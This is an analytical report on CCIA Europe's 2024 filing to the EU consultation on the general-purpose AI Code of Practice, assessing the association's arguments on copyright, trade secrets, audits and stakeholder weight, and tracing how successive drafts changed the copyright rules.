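# CCIA Europe's 2024 submission to the EU consultation on the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

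## What was the consultation, and what is known of CCIA Europe's filing?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It states the duties of "providers", the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, in fairly general terms, and the Code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Before they began, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, held a public consultation on what the Code should contain. CCIA Europe, a trade association of large technology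 companies, wanted a Code that stayed within the duties legislators had already agreed.

### The association and its stake

CCIA Europe is the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a not-for-profit founded in 1972. CCIA is based in Washington, with offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom, and says it represents a broad cross section of technology and communications firms. The members that matter for the Code are the very large ones. In February 2024, Brussels Signal (2024) named Amazon, Google and X among the companies behind the association. That September, two days after the consultation closed, Reuters listed Amazon, Google and Meta as members in *Tech giants push to dilute Europe's AI Act* (2024). A June 2025 Agence Europe report named Apple alongside Amazon, Meta and Google, and described the membership as large, mainly American, digital companies.

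Amazon, Google and Meta all develop general-purpose models, so the Code would apply to their products. A provider that breaks the rules on these models faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 billion, 3% is €9 billion. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary, notes that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets the fine. Copyright was another concern, because authors and artists who learned from a provider's disclosures that their work had been used to train a model might seek compensation, although Reuters noted that the courts were still testing that idea. Boniface de Champris, a senior policy manager at CCIA Europe, told Reuters that a good Code would let companies keep innovating. "If it's too narrow or too specific, that will become very difficult," he added.

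### What the AI Act already required

Article 53(1) of the Act places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model:

- (a) The provider keeps technical documentation about the model up to date and hands it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- (b) It gives information and documentation to "downstream" companies, those that build the model into their own AI systems.
- (c) It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That includes respecting rights reservations, the statements by which rightsholders bar text and data mining (automated analysis of large bodies of material) of their works.
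- (d) It publishes a summary of the content it used to train the model, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models with published weights are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model presents a systemic risk. They must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable or most widely used models. The legal definition covers significant effects on the EU market and on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread "at scale across the value chain" (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Article 55 places extra duties on providers of such models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), assess and mitigate the risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect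 the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These provisions leave much unspecified, such as how much detail a summary needs or how much a copyright policy has to cover. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice.

A provider that signs a code of practice can cite it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the authorities still judge each case on its facts, and adherence is not conclusive evidence. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission orders from the European standards bodies, carry more legal weight. Once such a standard is published, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. When the experts finished the Code, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, so of the two, only the Code was available.

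A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it can expect more requests for information. The Commission has announced that signatories will enjoy more trust, and that their commitments may count in their favour if it considers a fine. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the Union, and can write its own common rules if no adequate code emerges.

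The Code cannot legally create new duties, because a provider may refuse to sign it and comply with the AI Act in another way. But a provider that refuses takes on extra work and scrutiny, so CCIA Europe had good reason to dispute the wording of a voluntary text.

### The consultation and its deadline

The consultation opened on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024) invited responses from providers with operations in the EU, other businesses, civil society, rightsholders and academics. At the same time, the AI Office invited people and organisations to help draft the Code.

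The European AI Office's background paper, *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, describes a questionnaire in three parts. One part covered transparency and copyright, with four subsections matching the four duties of Article 53(1). Another covered systemic risk: which risks to include, how to identify and assess them, how to reduce them by technical means, and how a provider should manage them internally. The last and shortest part covered the later review and monitoring of the Code. Respondents could answer as much or as little as they liked and upload one additional document. The AI Office wanted to use the answers for the first draft of the Code and for its own template for the training-content summary.

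The original deadline was 10 September, which gave respondents six weeks in the middle of the Brussels summer recess. On 8 August eleven industry associations wrote to three Commission officials asking for at least two more weeks. CCIA Europe's *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024) was signed by the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the software alliance BSA, DOT Europe, Allied for Startups and others. Press coverage, such as Kroet's *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation*, put the number of associations at ten. The associations wrote that quality "should prevail over speed" and argued that they had to collect positions from their member companies, which needed time to prepare their own responses. They also reminded the Commission of its "Better Regulation" commitment to take holiday periods into account.

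The deadline was extended by eight days, to 18 September, according to the official form that COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, completed on 16 September. The timing suggests that the letter had something to do with the extension.

The AI Office received 427 submissions, which the European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) rounded to "almost 430". Correspondence over a later request for the documents mentions 22 from model providers, the companies that the Code would bind, and 11 from public authorities. CCIA Europe, as an association, was in neither group.

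### The missing text

No public copy of CCIA Europe's filing has been found, and its date and length are unknown. The joint letter shows only that the association meant to respond. Its library does include a response to a different AI Office consultation, on a scientific panel of independent experts (CCIA Europe, 2024), so the association does not keep all such papers private. Its web page on the Code, *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024), has video interviews but not the filing.

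Other respondents published their submissions. Besides COMMUNIA, they include the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), in *Multi-stakeholder Consultation on Trustworthy General Purpose AI* (2024), and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank. SIIA and CIPL both filed on the last day. CIPL (2024) urged the AI Office not to make the Code prescriptive and to scale its practices to the risk of each model, which is close to what de Champris was telling reporters that same week. But these submissions are not a reliable guide to CCIA Europe's position. SIIA's nearly 400 member companies, for instance, include academic publishers and financial information firms. Because it represents owners of content as well as users, its interests in a copyright rule differ from CCIA Europe's.

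The better substitutes for the filing come from CCIA Europe itself, though they vary in value. The closest in time and purpose is *The AIA Code of Practice*, a study by Padova and Thess (2024), two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. CCIA Europe commissioned the study and released it on 4 September 2024, two weeks before the deadline. According to the release, *Designing the AI Act Code of Practice* (2024), the study was meant to inform the drafting, but it is outside work and the association may not have adopted all of it. CCIA Europe (2024) also reported on a roundtable it hosted in October, where Padova presented four risks to the Code. In December, CCIA Europe (2024) publicly attacked the second draft for "far-reaching copyright measures" and mandatory third-party assessment. This is the most direct statement of the association's own position, but it concerns a draft that did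 not exist in September, so it is good evidence of what CCIA Europe opposed by the end of the year and weaker evidence of what it had filed.

The AI Office has not published CCIA Europe's filing. It warned respondents that it "may" publish contributions, but promised only a summary of aggregated results that would quote nobody directly. In January 2025 Robert Gorwa, a researcher at the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, used the EU's rules on access to documents to ask the Commission for every submission, in a request titled *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*. The Commission registered the request on 8 January, with a deadline of 29 January. It extended the deadline to 19 February and then missed that date too.

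After a further reply from the Commission, Gorwa offered to settle for the 22 documents from model providers. He argued that there was no need to consult respondents again because they had all accepted in advance that their answers might become public. He then had to send two reminders. The Commission eventually sent two messages, one with five attachments and one with fourteen, but the website that hosts the exchange still lists the outcome as unknown. Even if the Commission had released all 22 documents, they probably would not have included CCIA Europe's filing, since CCIA Europe is a trade association and not a model provider.

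### How a submission could reach the Code

The AI Office influenced the result of the consultation by writing the questions. It then set up four working groups, one for transparency and copyright and three for different aspects of systemic risk, and appointed chairs and vice-chairs to lead them. According to the European Commission's call for participants, the chairs were responsible for "synthesising submissions from the consultation and plenary participants". They were unpaid, and the AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence. One of them, the Frankfurt law professor Alexander Peukert, helped to develop the copyright rules, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*.

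Twelve days after the consultation closed, nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary (European Commission, 2024). The first draft followed on 14 November, and the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) named the consultation as one of the draft's foundations. A September filing could influence this draft most directly. The chairs published a second draft on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025, with a new round of written comments and meetings after each. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the statutory date of 2 May.

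The consultation also covered the template for the training-content summary, which the AI Office wrote itself rather than leaving to the chairs. It presented its preliminary ideas to the participants only once. Any comments CCIA Europe made on the summary therefore had to persuade officials. The stakes were also higher, because every provider must use the template whether or not it signs the Code.

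Most participants met the chairs only in four plenary sessions, where few of them could speak. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, criticised this arrangement in *Coded for Privileged Access*. It counted fifteen American companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half the total, including Google, Meta, Apple and Amazon. Press reports name all four as members of CCIA Europe. They could give the drafters their views directly, regardless of what happened to the association's paper.

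The fullest inside account comes from the co-chair responsible for the copyright rules. He declared that role as an interest, and was in effect assessing his own work. He defends the workshops on the grounds that Article 56 lets providers participate in the drafting while other groups may only "support" it, and that only providers carry the duties and can sign. He adds that any stakeholder could also ask the chairs for a separate meeting. He acknowledges that no rule bound the chairs to seek consensus, and that they adopted provisions that some or even most stakeholders rejected. The AI Office and other Commission departments gave the chairs legal advice during the process.

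After publication, the Code still needed providers to sign it and the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, to find it adequate. The adequacy finding came on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the final text was published on 10 July. The co-chair infers from this speed that the text already reflected the red lines of everyone who mattered (the chairs, the providers and the Commission). Nobody held a formal vote, and no single actor controlled all three of the drafting, the signing and the approval, so in his view the outcome cannot be credited to any one of them. The inference seems sound. It also means that providers had leverage until the end, because a Code that none of them signed would have failed.

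It is harder to trace a particular sentence back to a particular submission. Every chair signed a confidentiality declaration and may not disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without written approval from the AI Office. In the opening statement of the third draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they strove to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible".

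## What did CCIA Europe argue, and how strong were its arguments?

In the absence of the filing, the best guide to CCIA Europe's case is the study it commissioned from Padova and Thess, followed by its press release about its 16 October roundtable, *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024). The study is more careful, and most of its positions have some support in the AI Act. The press release takes stronger positions, and those on copyright and risk management go further than the Act allows.

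### No duties beyond the Act

Padova and Thess wanted the Code to clarify the Act's duties without adding "new obligations that go beyond the letter and the scope" of the Act. Their best legal ground is Article 53(4), available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance with the duties in Article 53(1). A measure that matches none of the Act's duties can't help demonstrate compliance, so a provider that signed up to it would take on a burden with no legal benefit.

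The Act leaves the drafters more room than this suggests. Under Article 56(2) (full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*), codes should cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and the article sets no maximum. Under Article 56(4), they should also contain commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. The Act has no such indicators, so legislators must have expected the Code to go beyond what is in the Act.

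The line between specifying a duty and adding one is harder to draw. Padova and Thess call the Act's obligations "extremely vague" and want concrete guidance, but any concrete guidance rules out some conduct that the vague wording would have allowed. They offer no test for whether guidance specifies a duty or adds one. A reasonable test is whether a measure serves a duty that the Act already names.

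In its questionnaire, for instance, the European AI Office suggested that a copyright policy might include a way of handling complaints from rightsholders. That passes the test, because authors need somewhere to report crawlers that ignore their opt-outs. The Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), whose members manage rights for over 167,000 screenwriters and directors, answered that providers should be liable if they refuse a licence available on fair terms. The Act contains no duty to take out licences, so this proposal fails the test and shows that at least one respondent was asking for what CCIA Europe feared.

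Padova and Thess also worry about the level of detail. They argue that a Code that is too detailed would ignore the differences between companies and go out of date quickly, while a very general one would have little practical use. They would set the level of detail separately for each obligation and rely heavily on what providers know. As a warning, they point to the codes of conduct under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Six years on, authorities had approved only two transnational codes and six national ones. But the explanation they cite is a costly and slow procedure, so the example supports efficient drafting more than a short text.

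SIIA similarly asked for flexibility and for alignment with international work such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, which Padova and Thess also recommend as a model. Article 56(1) supports alignment because it requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account. SIIA went further and urged caution about any requirement beyond current state-of-the-art practice. That is a weak standard for applying a new law, because the leading companies could meet their duties without changing their practices.

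### Copyright

CCIA had opposed new copyright rules in the AI Act while legislators were still negotiating it. In November 2023, it and five other associations signed DOT Europe's joint statement, *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023). The signatories argued that EU law already covered the issue because Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive permits text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, unless the rightsholder has opted out. They called further rules "out of place in the AI Act", which they saw as a law about health, safety and fundamental rights, and complained that no impact assessment supported such late additions. The complaint about haste was fair, since negotiators wrote most of the rules on general-purpose models in closed talks at the end of the process. Legislators still included the requirements for a copyright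 policy and a summary of training content.

That settled whether copyright belonged in the Act, but CCIA Europe still treated the question as open in its 2024 public statements. Its release announcing the study cited the EU copyright framework as an example of a topic outside the Act's scope. Its account of the October roundtable listed copyright law among the distractions that Padova thought the drafters should avoid "at all costs". CCIA Europe was wrong if it meant that the Code could not cover copyright. The Act's text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and Article 56(2) includes that duty in the Code's scope. If the experts had left copyright out, the AI Office could have found the Code inadequate and the Commission could have written its own rules.

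Padova and Thess make a narrower claim in the study. They list the copyright policy among the duties that the Code should specify, but want the Code to avoid "trying to interpret and making legal assessments of compliance with Union law on copyright". On this view, the Code could require providers to respect opt-outs and name someone responsible for the policy, but it could not decide whether training a model on a novel counts as text and data mining. Recital 108 of the Act, which DATUREX's *Recital 108* (2024) reproduces, is consistent with this view. Under the recital, the AI Office should monitor whether a provider has met its duties on the policy and the summary, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data, and the Act leaves the enforcement of copyright law unchanged.

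Other answers to the consultation show why the distinction mattered. The SAA told the European AI Office that generative AI goes beyond what the mining exception covers, so providers need licences for the works they use. COMMUNIA (2024), the public-domain campaign, assumed that providers may mine works under the exception and concentrated on making opt-outs work. It said a provider should remove an opted-out work from its datasets and keep it out of new models, but should not have to make an existing model unlearn it. If the SAA is right about the law, opt-outs hardly matter, because the provider needed permission all along. Only courts or legislators can settle that question, not thirteen independent experts, of whom only the two responsible for copyright were lawyers.

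Even so, no one can write a useful copyright chapter without interpreting some copyright law. COMMUNIA wanted providers to recognise signals that cover a whole website, such as robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated crawlers may not collect. It also wanted them to recognise signals attached to individual files, because authors often do not control the websites where their work appears. Deciding which signals providers must obey requires interpreting what counts as a valid opt-out under Article 4(3) of the Directive. Padova and Thess are right that the Code should not decide whether training is lawful, but a strict ban on interpretation would leave the policy without content.

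CCIA Europe has since defended the rules it once opposed. In March 2026, responding to a non-binding European Parliament report, de Champris told Brussels Signal (2026), "Let the Copyright Directive and AI Act do their job." Three months later, CCIA Europe called the existing copyright rules "a key enabler of AI innovation" in *Refocusing the EU copyright framework on its core purposes* (2026).

### Recital 106 and training outside the EU

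Padova and Thess give one example of a copyright question that the Code should avoid. It concerns a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and explain its purpose. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 106* page, any provider that places a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

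Suppose a French publisher has opted a novel out of text and data mining, but an American company copies it from a server in Virginia, trains a model on it in Oregon, and sells access to the model in France. Copyright is territorial, so the law that applies is that of the place where the copying happens. All the copying happened in the United States, so the company has not infringed EU copyright. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, its copyright policy should still have respected the opt-out.

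Padova and Thess do not say who is right; they call the question complex and want the Code not to address it. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar, argued against the recital in November 2024 in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*. He points out that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals alone cannot create rights or duties. Article 53(1)(c), the binding provision, does not mention copying abroad, so in his view the recital would widen a duty that it may only explain. He also thinks it odd to punish a provider for not complying with EU copyright law when it has respected all the copyright law that applied to it. Many providers also train on data collected by organisations such as Common Crawl or LAION. The Act does not bind those organisations, and a provider can hardly guarantee that they respected every opt-out.

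Quintais also reports opposing views. Abbamonte treats the duty as a condition of entering the EU market, which follows from the general rule that the Act applies to anyone who places a model there. Rosati argues that copying that is functionally essential to a model is part of the same process as offering the model in Europe, so EU law may govern both. Quintais answers that EU law treats mining and the later release of a model as separate acts. Peukert, one of the two experts who drafted the Code's copyright rules, had proposed a compromise in which the duty would depend on whether the provider scraped websites hosted on servers in the EU.

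Abbamonte's defence seems the strongest, because it does not need EU copyright law to apply in Virginia. Legislators can make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling a model in Europe, just as they can require an imported toy to meet EU safety rules wherever it was made. It is less clear that they did. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with "Union law", and if Union law does not apply to the copying, a provider can say that it has complied. A defender can reply that the same sentence requires providers to comply with opt-outs and sets no territorial limit. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) still described the recital as the central point of the dispute the following June, so Padova and Thess were right that the question was difficult and unsettled.

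The Code could still have addressed training outside the EU. Padova and Thess say that providers need legal certainty above all, and a company that trains in the United States needs to know whether its policy must cover that training. Signatories to a voluntary code can also promise to respect opt-outs wherever they train, without anyone deciding whether the law requires it. Quintais favoured this solution and saw signs of it in the first draft. But refusing to sign brings extra scrutiny, so a provider might feel that it had little choice.

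### Trade secrets and security

Padova and Thess hardly develop this argument. They list trade secrets and model security among the things the Code should protect, but give no reasons. SIIA went a little further by asking the drafters to weigh transparency against trade secrets and the risk of making models easier to attack. It also recommended basing disclosure on model cards, the short documents in which developers already describe their models. Neither gave an example of a disclosure that would help an attacker.

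The argument's strength depends on who receives the information. Providers give technical documentation to the AI Office or national authorities only on request, and Article 53(7) requires those authorities to keep it confidential, including any trade secrets. The same duty applies to information on systemic risk under Article 55(3). For downstream companies, Article 53(1)(b) makes disclosure subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. The Act had therefore already given the industry most of what it wanted in both cases.

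The public summary of training content is different because competitors can read it too. Recital 107, which the AI Office's questionnaire paraphrased, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", takes due account of trade secrets, and still helps copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The AI Office asked respondents what information a provider could justifiably withhold.

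COMMUNIA told the European AI Office that trade secrets should not prevent disclosure of any of the basic information it had requested, including, for scraped material, a list of the most-used web domains weighted by their share of the data. The SAA wanted the names of the websites scraped and of the rightsholders who had granted licences, because an author cannot act on being told only that a model learned from the internet. But it accepted that providers could share more sensitive details in confidence during licensing negotiations. CEPIC (2024), which represents the picture industry, also asked for transparency about input data. It reported that, in the first results, 70% to 80% of respondents backed including scraped, licensed and openly available content among the sources covered. The main disagreement was about how much detail to give on each.

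How a provider selects, filters and mixes its data could plausibly be a trade secret, but the fact that it scraped a well-known newspaper is harder to justify as one. The general principle of "trade secret protection" does not help separate the two, and Padova and Thess did not suggest where to draw the line.

### Who should have the most say

Article 56(3) says that the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities to "participate in the drawing-up" of codes, while civil society, industry, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". Padova and Thess conclude that providers should have more opportunity to comment and that their comments should carry more weight. They also argue on practical grounds that providers knew the technology, whereas the AI Office, set up only in May 2024, had yet to recruit many of its planned 140 staff. In October, CCIA Europe complained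 that providers made up only 5% of the participants, which it said already risked contradicting the Act.

The difference in wording is real, and recital 116 preserves it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, providers could be invited to participate, while the AI Office could consult civil society and others "where appropriate". But the recital also calls for codes to take account of "a diverse set of perspectives", and Article 56(4) requires due account of the interests of everyone concerned, "including affected persons". Providers thus have a stronger claim to take part in the drafting, but the Act does not say that their views should prevail. They know best what is feasible, but they also have the most to gain from light duties. Nicolas Moes of The Future Society, whom CCIA Europe interviewed in November 2024, stressed the need for civil society in the drafting. The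 wording is also awkward for CCIA Europe, because a trade association counts as "industry" and may only support the process.

The 5% figure is weak evidence of unfairness. It amounts to about 50 of the nearly 1,000 participants, and Padova and Thess note that few companies develop these models. The share would matter if participants had voted, but they did not. The providers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

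CCIA Europe could have made a better complaint, which is that independent experts wrote the Code even though Article 56(3) lists them only among those who may support the process. Padova and Thess had come close to this objection in August, when they warned against outsourcing the AI Office's role to outsiders who have no mandate or accountability under the Act.

### Risk management and third-party audits

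The objection to audits comes from the October roundtable, not the study. Padova raised concerns there about requirements such as third-party audits, which the AI Office's consultations had mentioned although the Act never required them. He was right about the consultation, whose questionnaire asked respondents how far they agreed that providers should involve third parties in risk assessment, use independent external evaluators and accept "external accountability measures such as third-party audits".

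He was also right about the text of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out evaluations, including adversarial testing, but does not require an outsider to do it. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page, which has the fullest wording on this point, says providers should test "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Neither Article 55 nor this passage mentions an audit, a further step in which an outsider checks a company's procedures and compliance.

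The best reply is that the recital's words "as appropriate" leave open when internal testing is enough. Article 56(2)(d) calls for codes to set out how providers should assess and manage systemic risks, in proportion to their severity and probability. A Code could therefore specify that outside testing is appropriate for the most dangerous capabilities, but demanding it for every model with systemic risk would leave almost no room for the internal testing that the recital allows. The G7 code of conduct, Padova and Thess's preferred benchmark, does not help the industry much here, because it also calls for a mix of internal and independent external testing.

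CCIA Europe's release also placed "internal risk management" outside the Act's scope. This was wrong, because Article 56(2)(d) expressly covers the management of systemic risks. The association may have been thinking of more specific items in the questionnaire, such as whistleblower protections and the resources a company sets aside for safety, which Article 55 does not mention. Objections to those items would have been reasonable, but CCIA Europe objected to the whole subject. CEPIC's report of the results suggests that few respondents shared that view, because it describes broad agreement across all groups on the need for a risk management framework covering a model's whole life.

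## How did the drafts treat its objections on copyright?

The experts tightened the copyright rules in the second draft, loosened them in the third, and tightened some of them again in the final chapter. They moved furthest toward CCIA Europe's position on datasets that providers obtain from others, eventually dropping the commitment that covered them. They moved away from its position on complaints and, in part, on opt-outs other than robots.txt.

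The table compares the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the third draft by Oliver and colleagues, and the final chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu. "Must" means a commitment that a provider accepts by signing the code.

| Rule | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
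|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the copyright policy | No duty to publish the policy itself | Must publish a summary | Summary optional | Summary optional |
| Crawling and robots.txt | Must obey | Must obey | Must obey | Must obey |
| Other opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Best efforts, for agreed protocols | Must obey agreed protocols |
| Third-party datasets | Due diligence before a contract | Due diligence, assurances and, failing those, sample checks | Reasonable efforts to learn whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
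| Infringing outputs | Reasonable measures | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts against repeated infringement | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards |
| Complaints | Optional | Must accept them, about the use of works | Must accept them, about breaches of the Code | Must accept them and act in reasonable time |

### Crawling, access and opt-outs

The rule on robots.txt hardly changed. Padova and Thess could have had little objection to it, since the Act itself requires providers to respect opt-outs. In the final chapter, the experts added a protection for providers, under which a new version of the protocol binds signatories only if the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains it, shows that AI companies and publishers can implement it.

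Opt-outs expressed outside robots.txt caused more problems. For example, a photographer might record an opt-out in a picture's metadata, the descriptive information in the file, and a newspaper might then publish the picture on a site whose robots.txt allows crawling. All three drafts asked providers only for "best efforts" to identify and obey such a signal. *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, pointed out that the duty to respect opt-outs in the Copyright Directive is absolute. A provider training in the EU could therefore meet its commitment under the Code and still lose the protection of the text and data mining exception.

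The final chapter has no "best efforts" limit. Signatories must obey other protocols if a standards organisation has adopted them, or if they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks at EU level. The second draft required only best efforts, but for any appropriate machine-readable signal. The final rule is therefore stricter, which went against CCIA Europe, but it covers fewer signals, which was in its favour. The photographer benefits only if her metadata format qualifies.

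The drafts also moved towards the association's position on talks about new opt-out standards. The first draft required larger signatories to join these talks whenever the Commission invited them, and let the Commission name solutions it expected providers to honour. From the second draft on, taking part was voluntary.

The transparency requirements became weaker for copyright policies but stricter for crawlers. Under the second draft, signatories had to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which the third draft and the final chapter only recommend. Under the third draft, signatories had to take "reasonable measures" to let rightsholders obtain information about crawlers. The final chapter commits them to publish this information and notify rightsholders automatically of changes.

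The rule on access to works moved permanently towards CCIA Europe's position. The mining exception covers only works to which the user has lawful access. The first draft required providers to ensure such access, while the second required them to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to do so. COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) objected that a duty to ensure lawful access in advance would be new, because a company arguably satisfies the Directive by not using illegal means to access a work. It added that only the Court of Justice can define "lawful access", and that interpreting copyright law goes beyond the proper application of the AI Act.

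That is very close to Padova and Thess's argument, though it came from outside the industry. Many rightsholders also attacked the measure at the January 2025 meeting on the draft, but for the opposite reason. They thought an "efforts" standard would weaken the law. In the third draft, the experts replaced the measure with a promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls. A provider can follow that rule without deciding what "lawful access" means in every case.

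### Outputs and complaints

A model that overfits, or fits its training data too closely, can reproduce passages from it. The second draft required signatories to make best efforts to prevent overfitting where it could lead to infringing output. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that large providers found the term too vague and said that some overfitting was necessary for a model to perform properly. COMMUNIA argued that Article 53(1)(c) concerns infringement at the input stage, so the Code should not regulate outputs at all.

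This argument is better than anything CCIA Europe is known to have said about outputs, but it relies on too narrow a reading of the Act. The article requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law and mentions opt-outs "in particular", which implies that the policy covers other things too. A model that prints most of a protected novel on request raises a copyright problem whatever its provider did about opt-outs. The objection is stronger when another company builds the product and its customers produce the infringing text, because the model's provider has less control.

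The third draft, in March, made a concession to CCIA Europe's side by limiting the measure on infringing output to models that memorise content so much that they repeatedly produce such output. It also spared open-source providers from having to ban infringing uses in their licences, which COMMUNIA welcomed because such a ban would have stopped the licences from counting as open source. The final chapter, in July, partly reversed the concession. It drops the word "repeatedly" and requires signatories to put technical safeguards in place, though only "appropriate and proportionate" ones. Open-source providers must also warn users in the documentation against infringing uses.

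The drafts were less consistent on complaints. The first only encouraged providers to accept them. The second required all but small and medium-sized companies to let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of specific works in training. The third limited complaints to breaches of the Code's commitments, so an author who believed that a company had trained on her book illegally had to point to a broken commitment, such as a crawler ignoring robots.txt, to use the procedure. The final chapter keeps this limit but requires signatories to deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time. The final rule is further from CCIA Europe's position than the first draft was.

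### Datasets obtained from others

Providers don't collect all their training data themselves. For example, a company might buy an archive of articles from a data broker and download a free collection of images that a research group scraped from the web, both containing work by people who had opted out of mining.

The first draft required the company to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract with the broker. The drafters encouraged the company to ask how the broker had identified and respected opt-outs. Because the rule was tied to contracts, it did little to cover free downloads.

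The second draft required much more. The company had to make reasonable efforts to get assurances from the broker about the articles' copyright status, lawful access to them and compliance with the limits of the text and data mining exceptions, and it had to check whether those assurances were plausible. For the free images, for which assurances were unlikely, it had to read the dataset's description and analyse random samples. It then had to document the assurances and, unless it was a small or medium-sized company, its own assessments.

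Sampling was a sensible way to follow the Act's rule against a work-by-work assessment, which the draft expressly respected. If 1% of the images came from sites that had opted out, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, so the company could learn that the dataset had a problem without checking a billion files. But for each sampled image, someone would still have to find out what the website's robots.txt contained on the day of the crawl and whether an exception applied anyway. Deciding whether an exception applied is a legal assessment of the kind Padova and Thess wanted to keep out of the Code.

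In the third draft, the only question left was whether the original crawlers had followed robots.txt. A company had to make reasonable efforts to find this out if it mined material that it had not crawled itself and that the rightsholders had not authorised. Checking the dataset's website or sending a request could be enough. A company that learned that the crawlers had ignored every opt-out would still have complied with the measure, which did not require it to remove any of the material.

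The final chapter dropped even that, and doesn't commit signatories to check anything. It does state that copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped and signatories used, especially where rightsholders had opted out. The photographer may still be able to sue over copying in the EU, but she can't complain under the Code that the company failed to ask where its images came from.

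CCIA Europe got everything it wanted on this rule, and the result is hard to defend. The dataset duty served the copyright policy that Article 53(1)(c) requires, so having such a duty did not in itself exceed the Act. The second draft's version was burdensome, but the third draft's question would have taken little effort to ask and would have been useful if the answer had carried a consequence. Without any rule, signatories must respect opt-outs when they crawl the web themselves but have no matching commitment when they download someone else's crawl. Providers are also still bound by the Act's general duty, but have lost the guidance that Padova and Thess said they needed.

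### Training outside the EU

The first two drafts followed recital 106, which extends the copyright-policy duty to training abroad, and restated it in a recital of their own. The experts removed that recital from the copyright section of the third draft and did not restore it. The final chapter mentions territory only in a reminder to signatories to check national copyright law before any relevant act "in the territory of the relevant Member State".

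This is the outcome Padova and Thess wanted on the legal question. But the commitments have no territorial limit. A signatory promises to have a copyright policy for every general-purpose model it places on the EU market and to use crawlers that obey robots.txt when it gathers training data. That wording does not exempt an American company that copies a French novel from a server in Virginia. The experts seem to have settled on the voluntary promise that Quintais had favoured.

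### Verdicts from both sides

Rightsholders thought the industry had won. On 28 March 2025, their organisations rejected the third draft, saying it undermined the AI Act. The Swedish rights alliance Rättighetsalliansen complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the drafters had weakened the measures further and restricted complaints. Its main worry was piracy sites. The second draft had covered "widely known" ones, but the third covered only those that European courts or authorities had recognised as such. The alliance argued that because court cases are slow, AI companies could take books, films and music from all the other piracy sites.

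The gap was real, but the Code could not make such copying legal, because the Directive requires a provider to have lawful access whether or not a site is on an official list. The final chapter still requires official recognition, but it replaces "reasonable efforts" to avoid the listed sites with a plain commitment to exclude them.

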